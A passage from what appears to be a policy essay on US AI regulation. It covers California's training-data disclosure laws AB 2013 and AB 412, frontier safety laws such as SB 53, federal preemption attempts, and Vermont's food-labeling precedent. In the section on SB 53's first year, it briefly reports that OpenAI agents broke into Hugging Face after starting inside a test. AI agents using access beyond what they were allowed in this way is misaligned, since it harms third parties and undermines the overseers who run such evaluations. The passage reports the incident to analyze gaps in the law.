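| Connecticut | SB 1295 | The public, about whether a company collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models | In force since July 2026 |
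| Colorado | AI Act of 2024 | Business customers, about the types of training data | Replaced in May 2026, before it took effect |

Connecticut's rule covers only one subject, but it applies to companies that AB 2013 does not cover. For example, a retailer that sells customer records for use in training must disclose this in its privacy notice.

The fact that other states have not copied AB 2013 is weak evidence that they think it failed. Each state needed its own breach-notification law because such laws protected only that state's residents, but anyone can already read the training-data summaries published under California's law. A second state would gain little from an identical law, though it could gain something from one with more precise requirements.

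Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, reviewed forty laws, rulings and policy documents, mostly from the EU and the United States. Like AB 2013, none of them created a general duty for developers to acknowledge to authors that their work was used in training. California came close to creating one in 2026.

### AB 412 and a direct answer for copyright owners

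Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412 in February 2025 to let copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their works. The April text, the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB412* (2025), would have required developers to document every registered work they knew they had used, make reasonable efforts to identify the rest, record who owned each one, and answer an owner's request within seven days.

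The California Assembly passed A.B. 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The bill then stalled until the following year, a delay that Mullin (2025) called a victory for innovation in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*. In June 2026, Bauer-Kahan accepted amendments that dropped the catalogue of works and kept only the duty to answer requests.

Under the June version, an illustrator would have sent the developer proof of her identity and the registration numbers of her drawings. The developer would have had 30 days to search its datasets, including for cropped or resized copies, and send her a list of what it found. Each day of delay after that would have counted as a separate violation worth at least $1,000. If 1,000 owners had each waited 100 days past the deadline, the developer could have owed $100 million. That is more than the $50 million value of the secret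 in the theory section's example, so silence would have cost the developer more than disclosure.

A late amendment weakened this threat by requiring owners to give 30 days' notice before suing. A developer could have answered within that time, so it could have ignored every request until someone threatened a lawsuit. The bill also covered little beyond works filed with the US Copyright Office, so an illustrator who had never registered her drawings would have gained nothing.

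OpenAI opposed the idea. Its copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told lawmakers that developers were collaborating more with copyright holders and cited a contract with the Associated Press, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). An illustrator has much less bargaining power than a news agency, and she can hardly ask to be paid for drawings she does not know OpenAI used.

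Other opponents doubted that developers could comply. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), a hearing transcript, records the dispute. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that software tolerant enough to recognize altered copies would inevitably produce false matches and miss real ones. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, testified that storage companies already sell products that find duplicate and near-duplicate files, and he gave the committee a working program. Zhao showed that a search is feasible, but not that its results would always be accurate.

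To find a work in its training data, a developer also needs something to search for. Mullin points out in an article on Techdirt's *ab 412* page that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works and that software companies can register code without revealing it. AB 412 let developers ask for more information, but not for a copy good enough to train on. A small, blurred image might have been enough to find a drawing, but secret code would have been harder to find.

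Some objections no longer applied to the bill. The founder of a three-person music app told the committee that he would have to document every song his users played and notify the owners, but Bauer-Kahan had agreed that day to remove the cataloguing duty. A coalition of opponents warned that anyone who comments on a webpage becomes a copyright owner and a potential plaintiff, although the bill did not cover unregistered comments.

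The coalition also argued that AB 2013 had made AB 412 unnecessary, so opponents could use a weak disclosure law to argue against a stronger one. The Senate staff analysis of AB 412 responds that under AB 2013, the owner of a work can learn whether a developer used it only by suing, which many artists cannot afford.

Federal copyright law posed a further risk to AB 412. Alajaji (2026), writing for EFF, told senators that the bill raised substantial preemption concerns because the Copyright Act has exclusive control of its subject. The staff thought the Act's express ban on state rights equivalent to copyright probably did not apply, because AB 412 gave owners information rather than control over copying. They were less sure whether a court would find that the bill obstructed the Act's purposes, since the Ninth Circuit has no clear test for that.

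Two Senate committees approved the bill, by 6 to 2 and 12 to 0. The California Senate Appropriations Committee then held it in committee on 13 August, according to its *SENATE Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026). The committee did not have to give a reason, so it is unclear whether cost, legal doubts or lobbying stopped the bill. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California's 2026 session has ended. Supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

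### Frontier safety laws spread faster

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI models helping people make biological weapons. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 had gone to the governor by June 2026 with nearly unanimous support from legislators, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report.

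California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Illinois added an independent auditor to check whether a developer follows its own policies.

Like SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws let companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. SB 53 requires a company that does so to describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. AB 2013 would benefit from a similar rule, because readers would at least know what kind of information was missing.

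The larger difference is that SB 53 makes a published plan binding. If a developer promises to run a test before release and then skips it, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. AB 2013 requires only a description of data already used, so its summaries contain no commitments to enforce. Developers can respond to SB 53 by promising less, as websites did in their privacy policies, but customers and governments may notice a thin safety plan more readily than a thin data summary.

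SB 53 also spread because it required less than its predecessor, the vetoed SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had weakened SB 53. New York's governor then had the RAISE Act rewritten to follow California's law more closely. Large developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so the laws mostly required them to continue. This fits the theory that states and firms accept a strict jurisdiction's rule more easily when it requires little of them.

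### What SB 53 missed in its first year

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the most serious known incident of the law's first year, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law defines "critical safety incidents" narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. The break-in did not meet this definition because nobody died and the agents had begun inside a test.

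The public learned about the break-in, but the outside investigation was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. A reporting duty would have given the state a basis for asking its own questions, though it would not have guaranteed a better investigation.

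The law's rule that developers must follow their own safety plans also proved hard to apply. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its safety plan required. OpenAI replied that the plan did not require them for that model. The dispute depended on the wording of OpenAI's own plan, much as a dispute over AB 2013 would depend on the meaning of "high-level summary."

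California has learned from these gaps. By mid-September 2026, Governor Newsom had signed new bills on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The state has not made comparable fixes to AB 2013. A vague data summary does no visible harm, so it gives legislators less reason to act than a break-in that makes headlines.

### What the executive order can do alone

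President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, three weeks before AB 2013 took effect. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also directed the Commerce Department to list problematic laws, including any that might compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment, a description that could fit AB 2013.

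The order does not itself cancel any law. State AI laws generally stay in force unless Congress preempts them or a court strikes them down, as Zhang and colleagues note. An agency can sometimes displace state law with its own rules, but only if Congress gave it that power. The order can still make a law expensive to keep, because a state has to pay lawyers and may lose grants.

The Federal Trade Commission went further in July 2026, seeking comment on a proposed policy statement that described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

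The Associated Press wrote on 14 June that the White House had given no indication that it would take a state to court over an AI law. In late November, however, Broadband Breakfast referred to suits by xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's AI Act. The later report names the state and the law, so the department probably did sue over that act, but it is not known to have sued over AB 2013.

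No court ruled on Colorado's act, because the state replaced it in May with a law based mainly on notices. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Colorado had already postponed the act after complaints from industry and its own governor. The order seems to have done little to deter most states. The Associated Press reports that state legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

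### Congress moves from a freeze toward a floor

Unlike the president, Congress has the power to override state AI laws, but it has repeatedly failed to agree on how to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House tried again with a framework in March 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."

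On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have faced federal rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

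AB 2013 would probably have fallen within that ban. Its disclosure duty applies when a product is released, but developers must describe how they built the product. If the draft had taken effect in January 2027, California could not have enforced AB 2013 until 2030, and the federal rules on catastrophic risk would not have replaced it. Members of both parties criticized the draft harshly, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

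Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill still in committee. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) says the ban is meant to match the functions the federal law would take over. The ban would therefore directly affect SB 53 and similar laws, but AB 2013 would probably survive because a summary of training data is not mainly about catastrophic risk.

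In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand and displace only weaker ones. This is harder to apply to disclosure than to pollution limits, where 5 grams is plainly stricter than 10. A state might require vague answers on twelve topics while a federal law required exact answers on five, and a court would have to decide which law protects people more.

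Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That makes a broad freeze less likely but does not guarantee a federal floor, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto what passes. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January expire, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it. For now, the state laws remain in force.

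### Proposals for a national training-data record

Two other federal bills are closer to AB 2013's subject. Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced one of them, the CLEAR Act, in February 2026, according to C4IP's *Council for Innovation Promotion Applauds Introduction of the Copyright Labeling and Ethical* (2026), a statement from a group that favors strong intellectual property rights. The bill would require developers to file a notice with the Copyright Office about the copyrighted works they trained on. The office would keep the notices in a public database, so readers could look in one place instead of on dozens of company websites.

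The TRAIN Act, one of the bills discussed in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026), is closer to AB 412. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used her work could subpoena the relevant training records. If the developer refused, a court could presume that the developer had copied the work.

That presumption would change a developer's incentives more than a small fine would. A vague answer under AB 2013 protects a company from people who might sue it, whereas refusing to disclose under the TRAIN Act would help those people win. Neither federal bill has become law, and both would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

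### One national rule or many state rules

The best argument for a single national rule is that complying with many different state rules would hurt small developers most. If each state's form costs $100,000 to prepare and 20 states write their own, a developer would pay $2 million, which is trivial for OpenAI but could bankrupt a startup. State definitions can also conflict. A company might have to count a "dataset" one way in California and another way in New York, so readers could not compare the results.

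Another objection is democratic. About 88% of Americans live outside California and cannot vote for its legislature, yet a secret published to comply with California law is no longer secret anywhere. Congress represents all Americans, and it can give a regulator subpoena powers, nationwide reach and access to classified information about threats, which no state can match. Trump also argues that conflicting state rules could slow an industry that is racing China. A uniform federal disclosure form could be stricter than AB 2013, as the EU's is, and easier to enforce.

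The case for state action starts with the fact that Congress has never passed a general privacy law. Waiting for one would have left Americans without breach notices or opt-out rights for two decades. States can act sooner and correct their mistakes, and they give Congress tested laws to copy. Federal regulators took much of their first car-exhaust standard from California. States can also protect people when federal policy changes, although this protection is weaker where a state needs federal permission, as the revoked car waivers show.

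Many legislatures are also harder to capture than one. A company that persuades a few members of Congress to weaken a national rule weakens it for everybody. In Illinois, by contrast, a bill stricter than California's passed almost unanimously. Legislators in other states can also answer the democratic objection by passing their own laws, unless Congress forbids it.

For training data, the cost argument is currently weak because there is no patchwork of laws like AB 2013. The comparison argument is stronger, since a common federal form would be more useful to readers than fifty versions of a "high-level summary." But it supports replacing state rules with a better federal rule. A freeze on state rules without a federal disclosure duty would leave readers with less information than they have now.

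### Vermont's food labels

Vermont, which has about 0.2% of the US population, has already pushed Congress into passing a national disclosure law. The state's 2014 law required the words "produced with genetic engineering" on many foods from 1 July 2016. Companies could owe up to $1,000 a day for each unlabeled product.

Food companies sued over Vermont's labeling requirement, partly on First Amendment grounds, and a federal judge refused to block it. Several of the largest companies, including General Mills and Campbell's, then announced that they would label their products nationwide, because separate packaging and deliveries for Vermont would have cost too much. Coca-Cola warned that some of its less popular products might be temporarily unavailable in Vermont's shops. The industry also asked Congress for a single national rule.

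Congress responded within weeks with a national standard, which President Obama signed on 29 July 2016. It preempted Vermont's law immediately but did not require labels until 2022. Companies could use a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone instead of plain words. The Agriculture Department exempted many highly refined ingredients, which a federal appeals court faulted in 2025. Congress also gave the department no power to fine companies or recall unlabeled food. The national standard was therefore weaker than Vermont's law, but it gave shoppers in most other states a legal right to information they had lacked.

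Vermont's law partly resembles AB 2013. Both laws require disclosure from any company that sells in the state, and in both cases companies sued, failed to get an early injunction and published the same information for everyone. California's market is far larger than Vermont's, which should give it more influence.

Vermont's law prescribed the exact words companies had to use and set a daily penalty, so they urgently needed Congress to override it. AB 2013's deadline passed without comparable disruption, and a developer that has posted 300 vague words has little reason to spend money lobbying for a federal replacement. The pressure for a national AI law comes mostly from other state rules, such as those on safety and hiring. Among California's training-data bills, AB 412 was closer to Vermont's law because it required specific answers and carried penalties of $1,000 a day, but the Appropriations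 Committee stopped it, so no developer had to seek relief from Congress.
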